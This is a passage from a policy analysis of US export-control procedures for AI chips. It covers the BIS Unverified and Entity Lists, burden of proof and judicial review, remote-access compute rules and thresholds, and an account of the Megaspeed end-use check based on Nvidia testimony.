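I think the defence succeeds where a government has shown that it responds to this kind of pressure and BIS says openly that it listed the company because of the government's refusal. Saying so would be a very small burden on BIS and would partly protect the company's reputation.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof falls on different parties at different stages.

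| Decision | Who must show what | What the affected party gets |
|---|---|---|
| Add to the Unverified List | BIS: it couldn't complete a check satisfactorily, for reasons outside US control | Publication of its name and address |
| Remove from the Unverified List | The company: it is a legitimate and reliable recipient | A written decision |
| Add to the Entity List | US officials: reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe the company is involved in harmful activity or poses a significant risk | A published entry, usually with a brief reason |
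| Remove from the Entity List | The company: enough to satisfy every voting department | A written decision |
| Refuse a licence | BIS: the application doesn't meet the licensing policy | An internal appeal and a reasoned decision |
| Impose a civil penalty | The government: a violation took place | Notice and a formal hearing |

A company under inspection has to account for its goods. It has the invoices and the keys to the warehouse, while BIS has a packing list and an officer visiting for an afternoon. Putting the burden of proof on the party with the evidence makes sense as long as an honest party would actually have it.

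If a ministry blocks the visit, that evidence does not help the company. The regulation, as reproduced in the eCFR, lets BIS accept another form of verification but gives the company no right to insist on one.

The Entity List standard, which requires "specific and articulable facts", is more demanding on paper. In 2008 a commenter who had worked on licence reviews in government warned that much of the intelligence behind such decisions was poor or out of date. The commenter wanted BIS to use only reports less than two years old that the Director of National Intelligence had certified. BIS refused, because a fixed rule might exclude reliable information, and left the committee to judge each report. An old report can be accurate, but the listed company normally can't see it and so can't point out what has changed since it was written.

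A company also cannot defend itself by showing that it obeyed its own country's law. BIS declined to limit listings in that way, and rejected a proposal to judge them mainly by international standards, because the list is meant to protect US interests. This is reasonable for a national export control, though companies abroad have no say in what those interests are.

### Notice, reasons and asking to be removed

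Two commenters on the 2008 rule asked BIS to warn a company and let it respond before listing it. BIS refused, arguing that the company could ask for removal later and could appeal if BIS denied a licence for a shipment to it. BIS gave the same answer to a commenter who wanted a right of appeal against the committee's decisions.

Appealing a licence refusal is a poor substitute for appealing a listing. A supplier first has to be willing to apply for the licence, and many will find another customer instead. The appeal then concerns only one shipment, and BIS will normally have refused the licence because the company is on the list, so winning would require BIS to make an exception to its own policy.

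*Appeals and Judicial Review*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives anyone directly harmed by an administrative decision 45 days to appeal to the head of BIS. The person may ask for an informal hearing and receives a written decision with reasons. The same rules exclude requests to leave either list. When the End-User Review Committee answers a removal request, BIS requires the reply to contain only the decision and a statement that it is final. So BIS has to explain why it won't allow a shipment to a company, but not why it is keeping that company on the list.

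A company asks to be removed from the Entity List by writing to the committee's chair with its reasons and supporting information. The departments have 30 days to vote once the chair circulates the request, but the procedure sets no deadline for circulating it. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that a request to leave either the Entity List or the Unverified List takes 15 hours to prepare. That might be right for a company that has moved and needs to prove its new address. A manufacturer trying to rebut an allegation it has seen only in one sentence of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, will probably need more time, including time with a lawyer.

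The committee should also regularly review whether the grounds for each entry on the list still apply, so in principle a company can come off the list without asking.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes explanations of successful removal requests, but they give later applicants little help. *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) removed a Chinese company because "additional information" had persuaded BIS that the company didn't pose a significant risk. BIS didn't specify whether that information was a set of shipping records, a change of ownership or a promise to drop a customer, so another company would struggle to follow the example.

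An especially worrying comment from 2008 was that some companies had never heard that they were deemed to have failed a check, in some cases because nobody had attempted one. BIS replied that the committee could look into the circumstances before voting and that a company could seek removal afterwards. But the Unverified List doesn't go through the committee, so the first safeguard doesn't apply to it.

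### What a court will hear

Most people who think a US agency has treated them unfairly can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make decisions. A court then decides whether the agency had enough evidence, explained itself properly and stayed within its powers. Congress has excluded export controls from most of the APA. The current exclusion, section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), removes both judicial review under the APA and the duty to consult the public on new rules, with exceptions for certain penalty proceedings. A 1979 statute had already exempted export controls from the APA's judicial-review provisions.

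A company can still argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, shows how hard that argument is to win.

Changji Esquel ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. In July 2020 the Commerce Department put it and ten other Chinese companies on the Entity List over human-rights abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, and accused Changji of using forced labour. Changji denied this, petitioned unsuccessfully for removal and then sued. It asked for a preliminary injunction to suspend the listing while the case continued.

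Changji argued mainly from the text of the export-control statute. The provision requiring a list of dangerous foreign parties refers to a policy on weapons, terrorism, threatening military programmes and critical infrastructure. Human rights appear only in a separate passage on foreign policy. Changji concluded that the department couldn't list companies for human-rights abuses.

The court disagreed. The statute also lets the department take "any other action" needed to carry it out unless the law prohibits that action, and nothing in the statute prohibits listing human-rights abusers. To win, Changji had to show that the department had plainly violated a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory", and an ordinary mistake in reading the statute would not be enough. The court compared such claims to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that seldom works.

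Changji's other argument, which matters more for end-use checks, was that the department had not given the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires. The court doubted that a company could bring an ultra vires claim over an agency's breach of its own regulations. The judges said that even if it could, they would not examine whether the facts or the explanation were good enough, because that would bring back the review that Congress had excluded.

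The factual standard for the Entity List may still restrain officials, since other departments can ask to see the facts before they vote. But a company can't realistically get a court to enforce that standard. A company that BIS listed because of its government's refusal would face much the same obstacle as Changji. It would have to find a clear prohibition on such listings in the statute, and the court's broad reading of "any other action" makes that unlikely.

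The decision concerned only the preliminary injunction, and the appeal didn't resolve Changji's separate claim that it had been denied constitutional due process. The Supreme Court has since stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, considers this a particular concern for agencies such as BIS, which relies heavily on the phrase "national security" and has stretched its scope without clear justification. The change may not matter much for individual listings, because the Supreme Court based its ruling on the APA's instructions to judges, which section 4821 excludes, and the court in Changji's case used a test that was already more favourable to the agency than the old rule of deference.

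### What ordinary review would add

A case about a different list gives some idea of what companies are missing. The Defense Department publishes a list of "Chinese military companies", and companies on it can sue under the APA. DJI, the Chinese drone manufacturer, did so, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in August 2026 in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*.

DJI lost three of its four arguments. It objected that the department had never warned it before a listing, but the judges held that the Constitution did not require a warning, because DJI hadn't shown that it had lost a protected interest. DJI had lost some customers but still led the world market. A company that a listing had nearly put out of business might have a stronger case, although a foreign company with no presence in the United States could struggle to claim any constitutional protection.

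DJI also disputed the evidence that it received Chinese government assistance. The department relied on a news article about the benefits of an official status that DJI held. The court found this sufficient under the ordinary standard of review, which is easy for an agency to meet.

DJI won its appeal over a finding that it contributed to China's defence industry. The department had blacked out everything under that heading in the version of the report that DJI received. The trial judge had upheld the finding based on other material, without opening the classified version. The appeals court held that a judge must assess the agency's actual reasons and can't supply better ones, and sent the issue back. The trial judge may now read the classified explanation and decide whether it supports the finding.

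DJI is still on the list and may never see the evidence. But someone outside the department can read the real reason and reject it, a review Changji could not get.

### Secrecy and speed, or reasons and review

The government has a serious case for acting first and saying little. A company that learns of a coming listing can place large orders before the listing takes effect, or move what it already has. A detailed explanation might reveal that US intelligence can read a company's email. Unlike a criminal conviction, a listing restricts future trade in American goods, to which no foreign company has a general right, and officials can reverse it. If BIS had to defend each entry in court with full evidence, it would list fewer companies and list them later, possibly after the chips were gone.

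Critics can accept most of this and still object to the present system. The need for speed explains why BIS doesn't hold a hearing before a listing, but not why it shouldn't provide one two months later. Courts can also handle classified information. Where judicial review is available, BIS's own rules already allow it to show such information to a judge privately, without the other side present, though that provision doesn't create a right to review.

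The case for secrecy is particularly weak for the Unverified List. If an officer counted 232 servers instead of 250, the manager was probably in the room, so telling the company that it was listed because of the 18 missing servers reveals no secret. Telling a company that officials went to an old address, or that its ministry didn't reply, wouldn't usually endanger anyone either. Without that information, an honest company may spend months assembling invoices when BIS only needed its new address.

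The Entity List is a harder case, because its entries are often based on intelligence. Even there, BIS told the public that Dentun had exported electronics to Russia and evaded a check, so it can sometimes give a useful reason without exposing a source. In 2008 a commenter recommended that BIS give exporters the reason for each entry, citing a warning list published by Japan's trade ministry as a model. BIS said this might be useful but did not change its list.

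More review would take up staff time, and BIS is already short of staff. BIS would probably also lose some cases because its files are incomplete, but that is a better reason to keep good files than to avoid review.

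## What buyers of AI chips must now account for

US officials may ask anyone who holds AI chips where the chips are, who controls them and who uses their computing power. An end-use check answers the first question fairly well, because an officer can read the serial number on a server. To find out who controls the chips, the officer has to rely on contracts and company registers, which may not name the real owner. A visit is least useful for finding out who uses the computing power, since the user may be a company in Shenzhen that connects only remotely.

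BIS has gradually taken on the harder questions of who owns the buyer and who uses the chips. In October 2022 it mainly restricted shipments of AI chips to China. In November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, and in November 2026 to data centres elsewhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre in Malaysia may now have to account for who its customers are, as well as for its servers.

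### Where are the chips?

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China. One of the few estimates comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is probably so wide largely because they worked from public evidence, such as press reports, and had to guess how much smuggling never becomes public.

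The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It drew that figure from sales contracts, company filings and interviews, so the total includes only the sales its reporters found.

Since President Trump returned to office, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of chips, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The department gave these totals on 16 November in a joint statement with the Commerce Department about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that BIS had inspected. The statement also mentions an eighteen-fold rise in fines over the previous administration, but that figure covers all kinds of export-control cases.

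The March 2026 indictment over $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers is presumably a large part of the total. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000, the indictment covers about 8,300 servers, or 67,000 chips. This one alleged scheme would then have involved nearly half as many chips as Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024, though the two figures may cover different periods. If the allegations are true, the bottom of their range looks much too low.

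### Chips that report their own location

An inspector can confirm that servers are at an intermediary's site during a visit, but they may be moved afterward. Several proposals would have chips report their location between visits. The best known is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. As introduced, the bill directed the Commerce Department to require location verification on exported advanced chips within six months. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing location-verification software that customers could choose to install. BIS does not list location reporting among the new requirements in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

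One method uses the speed of light to limit where a chip could be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

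A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, so a slow reply proves little. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because a chip can't look nearer than it is unless somebody extracts its key and answers from another machine.

The Malaysian firm that bought 250 servers could show an officer only 232. If the servers had reported daily, the 212 in racks would have months of replies on record, while the 20 in boxes and the six away for repair would not be replying. The twelve that the firm sold might not be replying either, or they might be replying from elsewhere in Malaysia, which a measurement this coarse couldn't distinguish from the declared site. The officer would still arrive with a list of machines to ask about, and BIS, which had about a dozen officers abroad in 2025, could send them first to the sites where many chips had stopped replying.

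A chip that stops reporting would be the kind of anomaly a duty to explain is meant to handle. A chip can stop because it breaks, its owner unplugs it, a firewall blocks the message, or smugglers deliberately take it off the network. BIS would need to decide how long a chip may go without reporting before its owner must account for it, and what evidence would suffice. For a failed chip, a return receipt from the manufacturer seems reasonable.

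Location reports would not catch a firm that lends its servers to a neighbour, or identify the owner of the chips or the people logging in to them. A chip in Kuala Lumpur would correctly report its location even while training a model for a Chinese company. Some buyers may also dislike owning hardware that reports to an American company, and a few might choose Chinese chips for that reason.

### Who controls the chips?

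Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts the number of embargoed countries at more than 20, including China. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore requires a licence, even if the subsidiary keeps its servers exactly where the paperwork says they are.

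BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the parent-company requirement had not lapsed, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Exporters could have wondered whether it had, because some older requirements had become entangled with those of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The outgoing Biden administration issued that rule in January 2025, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* also reads the 2026 guidance as saying that the parent-company requirement had remained fully in force throughout.

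BIS was less strict with chips already in place. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise comply with the EAR need not stop using, storing or servicing those chips. This seems fair to operators who bought chips during the year of confusion. It also means that an inspector in Singapore may find Chinese-controlled chips that the operator is allowed to keep using.

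#### Warning signs before a sale

The exporter is usually the first to ask who controls a buyer. On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published advice for companies that sell AI chips, titled *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. According to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, the guidance lists red flags in customers and transactions, and the steps exporters should take to investigate them.

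Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security released industry guidance on preventing diversion* picks out three of those steps. The exporter should verify when the customer was incorporated, who owns it, and whether its data centre can run what it has ordered. The incorporation date is easy to check and surprisingly useful. A company founded after October 2022 that immediately wants thousands of restricted chips may be an ambitious start-up, or it may exist only to get around the restrictions. Checking the data centre, as officials do in a pre-license check, helps establish where the chips will go and who will control them.

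Suppose a four-month-old company in Kuala Lumpur orders 250 servers for $75 million and won't say who its shareholders are. Under the general BIS rule on red flags, the exporter should drop the sale or refer it to BIS unless it can resolve the doubt. The customer's failure to answer is enough to stop the shipment, even if the exporter can't establish that the customer is a front.

If the exporter ships anyway, it may find it hard to plead ignorance later, because "knowledge" under the EAR includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* treats the May 2025 documents as preparation for more cases based on this standard. The guidance doesn't create a new offence, but a seller who shipped despite three of the published warning signs has a weak defence. Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era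 AI Diffusion Rule* adds that sellers must carry out heightened due diligence and avoid "self-blinding", with civil or criminal penalties for violations.

The exporter still judges the explanation, even though it stands to lose a $75 million sale, and it does so only once, before the chips ship. If a Chinese investor buys the customer a year later, control of the customer changes even though the servers stay where they are.

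#### Headquarters as a dividing line

BIS's interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, exempts buyers headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries from the new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one build identical data centres in Johor, only the Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence.

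BIS presumably trusts headquarters more than location here because it can more easily demand documents from an American parent or fine it. In exchange, it requires reports, which according to Morrison Foerster must come from whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. BIS's record of who received the chips therefore comes from a party that may know little about what happens to them next. The exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement, so the American company's data centre remains subject to the separate restrictions on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

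The rule applies a stricter version of the same reasoning to chip factories. BIS already presumed that certain advanced logic chips were restricted data-centre chips unless the companies involved could show otherwise. Morrison Foerster explains that when a designer lacks approved or authorised status, the factory now has fewer ways to rebut the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. This is close to a pure duty to explain, because the burden is on the companies to show that a chip isn't meant for a forbidden data centre, and BIS decides which explanations it will accept.

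### Who uses the computing power?

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy AI chips could often rent them. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. The customer received the results of a calculation, and no hardware or controlled software crossed a border.

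In May 2025, according to Hughes Hubbard, BIS warned in a policy statement that data-centre providers may need a licence when chips are used to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS was concerned about models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It added that it might put a foreign provider on the Entity List for helping to train such a model, even if the provider had broken no rule.

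A provider could rarely apply that test with confidence. It would have to know what a customer's model was for, and the same model can summarise documents for a bank or an intelligence service.

The House of Representatives passed a more direct measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreign access to controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November 2026 rule instead regulates the movement of the chips and changes in what their owner uses them for, so BIS doesn't have to treat the rental itself as an export. Wiley Rein therefore concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position but doesn't entirely overturn it.

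#### The threshold

Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule also covers an owner that takes on such customers later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will judge applications case by case. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

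"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, one multiplies the trillions of operations it can perform per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. If the Malaysian firm's 250 servers contain H100s, it has 2,000 chips and could rent out about 38 per cent of them to Chinese companies before anyone needed a licence. Newer chips are faster, so the limit allows fewer of them.

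Running for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly the amount of training at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, though it is far below what the leading laboratories use now. Because the chip threshold limits computing speed, not total computation, a customer could train a substantial model without crossing it by taking longer.

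A customer could also split its business among several operators. BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rents 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators has 3,500 chips, but each operator is under the limit. Training one model across the five sites would be awkward because the connections between them are slow, but running a finished model for users would be easy. No single operator would see anything odd, so an inspector would have to compare the records of all five.

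It also matters whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. Wiley Rein describes computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. A data centre operator with ten small Chinese customers could be under the limit for each one but over it for all ten combined. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how to add up computing power to be among the main subjects.

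The new test is much better than the old one in one respect, because an operator can find out how many chips it has rented to a customer and where the customer's parent is based without knowing what the chips are used for. But the exemption for commercial recommender systems still depends on that use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that the computing must be exclusively for recommender systems and that the parties must meet reporting requirements. A customer could use the same chips to recommend videos by day and train a language model by night, so the operator would have to monitor the customer's work or trust the report.

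#### Ninety days for existing customers

Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to such companies before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. Johnson describes the 90 days as time for companies with pending or continuing chip sales, but the provision concerns computing services. Morrison Foerster notes a separate 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way.

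An operator must have the licence by the deadline, so if it applies in late January, it depends on BIS deciding within weeks. If it carries on without a licence, it may "face future export restrictions". That threat should matter much more to an operator that replaces its chips every few years than to one that has bought all it needs.

Some operators will struggle to explain what they did before November 2026. The 2009 and 2014 opinions gave them good reason to think that renting out computing power was outside the EAR, so they had no obvious reason to record where each customer's parent company was based. Yet Morrison Foerster says that, in the rule, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers. It would be unfair to infer much from missing customer files from before November 2026, though missing files from 2027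 onwards would be more suspicious.

### Records that could support an explanation

According to BIS's summary, the rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including direct and indirect ownership. It also attaches reporting requirements to some of the exemptions. The summary does not mention routine inspections of data centres or a duty to log who used which chips and when. The rule amends Part 762, the EAR's record-keeping rules, but that amendment could concern sales contracts rather than computing logs.

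End-use checks and the EAR's five-year record-keeping duty fill some of the gap. BIS may also attach conditions to a data centre's licence, and could use them to require access logs or an annual visit. An operator just below the threshold needs no licence and so would face no such conditions, even though its figures are the ones BIS would most want to confirm.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been more explicit about chips that it allows into China itself. Under a January 2026 rule, an exporter seeking a licence for certain chips has to show, among other things, that the final recipient will screen its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access. This makes the recipient responsible for knowing who logs in, but an inspector would still need the recipient's records to check whether it had screened anyone.

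A simple daily ledger of how many chips the operator had assigned to each customer would help a lot. The operator would keep it with the contracts, payments and ownership documents, and an officer could compare it with evidence that is harder to fake. Suppose the Malaysian firm's ledger shows 150 servers rented to local businesses and 100 idle for the whole of March, but the electricity company's records show a steady 2.5 megawatts, which is what all 250 servers would draw when busy. The 100 servers listed as idle were therefore running something, and they contain 800 chips, or about 12.6 million TPP, which is just over the threshold.

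The firm might have been testing new equipment or training its own model, and it could produce staff records and job logs to support that. If it had no such evidence, the officer would have good grounds for suspicion but would not know who the user was. The firm could also pass this test with a false ledger by writing a Malaysian reseller's name beside the 100 servers. The officer would then need the reseller's ledger, and perhaps that of the reseller's customer. BIS expects operators to look for indirect supply as well, but an operator has little power to inspect another company's records.

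### Governments that tolerate evasion

BIS has threatened trade measures against countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and the foreign companies and individuals involved could face a temporary ban on exports to them. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the five that already need licences, after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The summary of the rule gives no test for whether a government is tolerating evasion. A government might refuse to investigate a known smuggler, investigate and find nothing, or lack the staff to investigate. Only the first is clearly tolerance, but the three could look much alike to US officials.

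AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that Singapore's ministries responded on 17 November that they were studying the measure. According to EconoTimes, they were also talking to affected companies and US officials about its scope, and looking for ways to keep trusted access to advanced chips for legitimate businesses. Malaysia pointed to permits it introduced in July 2025 for high-performance American AI chips leaving or passing through the country. Its trade ministry was checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix had later left lawfully.

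Permits of this kind could make end-use checks much better. If a manager in Kuala Lumpur says that twelve missing servers went to a buyer in Thailand, the officer could ask the Malaysian government, which wasn't involved in the sale, whether anyone obtained a permit for them. But the permits cover only chips that leave Malaysia, and a data centre can rent computing power to a company in China without moving any chips.

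## Megaspeed: an end-use check on an AI chip buyer

Megaspeed International is a Singaporean company that runs data centres and rents out computing power. Malaysia's trade ministry has been tracing the chip imports of its subsidiary, Speedmatrix. US agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025, and BIS put the company on the Entity List in November 2026. In their public account of the case, US officials did not disclose what the check found.

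The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave that account in a short joint statement on 16 November. Most of the other detail comes from testimony by Nvidia, which designs the chips. The chairmen of two House committees interviewed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 1 December and its general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. They released both transcripts, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release transcript of Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter interview*. The chairmen want stronger export controls, so the passages they highlighted may be the ones least favorable to Nvidia.

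| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation into Megaspeed | Official |
| Late 2024 | Commerce carries out post-shipment verifications on Megaspeed | Testimony |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Official |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officials carry out the end-use check | Official |
| June or October 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | June is official, October is testimony |
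| August 2025 | Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, leaves | Company statement |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files the rule that adds seven companies to the Entity List | Official |

### Before the June visit

Commerce began its investigation after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. Teter testified that US authorities were already seeking records about Megaspeed in late 2024, months before the broad request of May 2025 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*, 2026). According to the index to his interview, Nvidia also knew about the post-shipment verifications at that time (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

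The June visit was therefore probably not the first. BIS checks so few buyers that a second check within a year must be unusual, which suggests that the earlier checks left officials with doubts. But the investigation may have given them other reasons to return.

Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed when it took the company on as a customer. Teter said the review raised no "red flags", although Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). The lack of revenue is easy to excuse, since a company building its first data centre has nothing to sell yet. The unclear ownership is more serious, because a seller that doesn't know who owns its customer can't rule out a Chinese parent, and so doesn't know whether it may ship without a licence.

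### What the check could have found

The joint statement describes an "on-site, in-person, end-use check at Megaspeed", which BIS agents carried out with Singaporean law enforcement officials. They also interviewed Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The departments did not grade the check.

The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. This makes it somewhat less likely that the visit found nothing wrong, but Commerce was investigating before the visit and could have continued regardless of what the agents saw. Even if they had found every server where it should be, prosecutors might still have wanted to know who owned the company or who was using the servers.

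BIS doesn't appear to have used the Unverified List. The June check cannot have led to a listing before July 2026, because BIS made no changes to the list between the check and then, and the list's only Singaporean entry was much older.

If the agents couldn't establish what had happened to the chips, the Unverified List would have been a sensible next step. To keep buying, Megaspeed would have had to sign a UVL statement, which would have opened its past purchases to further checks. BIS may have thought this too mild for a company under criminal investigation, but it could have used the list while prosecutors built their case.

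The agents may also have been in the wrong country to count the hardware. The departments did not give the address of the check, but Singaporean police have no powers in Malaysia, where Megaspeed had facilities that Nvidia later tried to inspect. A visit to an office in Singapore could have produced contracts, invoices and an interview, but BIS would have needed Malaysia's agreement and another visit to count servers there, and the departments mention no such visit.

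Combining a check with a criminal investigation also makes the answers harder to interpret. A manager who won't explain a gap in an ordinary check risks losing future trade. When there is also a criminal investigation, the explanation may become evidence in a prosecution, and a competent lawyer would probably advise the manager to say very little. Honest and dishonest managers would get the same advice, so their silence wouldn't tell officials much about where the servers were.

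### The crates in Malaysia

Nvidia tried to inspect Megaspeed's Malaysian facilities itself. Teter testified that his team reported it could not open crates there because, according to Megaspeed, the Malaysian government was conducting its own inspection. Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) quotes his reaction, "Let's block them," which he dated to October 2025.

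Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes, according to Forlini (2026), *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*. In Teter's account, Megaspeed gave a reason why it couldn't open them. The difference would have mattered a great deal if BIS had been the inspector, because BIS treats obstruction by a company more harshly than obstruction by its government.

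Megaspeed's explanation was also easy to test, because the Malaysian government could have confirmed or denied that it was inspecting the site. But Teter said he wanted his people to see everything, and he decided on the block because they had been refused, "for whatever reason". A private seller can do this because it doesn't have to supply anyone. This is harsh on a buyer whose government really has closed the building, but Nvidia could have lifted the block after a successful visit.

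#### How much Nvidia had verified

Teter said Nvidia's team had not physically verified every chip at Megaspeed and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion. Inspectors can detect a large diversion without verifying every chip. Suppose inspectors at a hypothetical site open 20 of its 1,000 crates at random. They have about a 1 per cent chance of missing every empty crate if 200 are empty, and about an 82 per cent chance if ten are.

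This works only if the inspectors choose which crates to open. They can't learn what is in a closed crate by looking at racks, however many the owner shows them.

Nvidia seems to have had a fairly high tolerance for missing chips. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), in 2025 Teter might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 chips from Blackwell, one of Nvidia's most advanced lines, as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips would fill about six servers. At a site with 10,000 chips, they would be half a per cent of the total, and repairs or a clerical error could explain why they were missing.

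But if Nvidia ignored a gap of 50 chips at each of 100 customers, 5,000 chips could disappear without anyone asking about them. A smuggler who knew how large a gap Nvidia ignored could stay just under it. Nvidia could have asked for repair receipts without assuming the customer was a smuggler.

#### June or October

The departments date Nvidia's block to June, while Teter dated it to October. He testified that Nvidia had not given the government the June date, and suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting". He was certain about October but less sure that nothing had happened earlier.

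If the June date is correct, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks of the government's request for records. If the October date is correct, Megaspeed could have kept buying for about four months after US agents visited it, and the official chronology is wrong about the main step anyone took to stop sales in 2025. Jensen Huang told the House chairmen that Megaspeed was a small customer by the time of the block, so it may not have bought many chips between the two dates. He also said he couldn't confirm when the sales stopped.

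Neither date shows when Megaspeed stopped receiving Nvidia chips. Nvidia also supplies chips through equipment manufacturers, which build them into servers and sell these to data centres. Teter said that Nvidia can see who these manufacturers' customers are but does not automatically tell the manufacturers when it blocks a company. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that Nvidia may not have told them that it had blocked Megaspeed.

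A manufacturer could therefore have gone on supplying Megaspeed in good faith. This is a serious weakness in relying on the seller, because a "no sell" list binds only the company that keeps it, whereas every supplier must comply with an Entity List entry. Teter accepted that Nvidia must not ship to a manufacturer if Nvidia knows the chips will go to a cloud company that is diverting them.

### Megaspeed's answer

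Megaspeed has said that it cooperated with US inspections and takes export-control laws seriously (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the testimony about the crates, because Megaspeed could have cooperated fully with US agents in June and still turned away Nvidia's inspectors in October.

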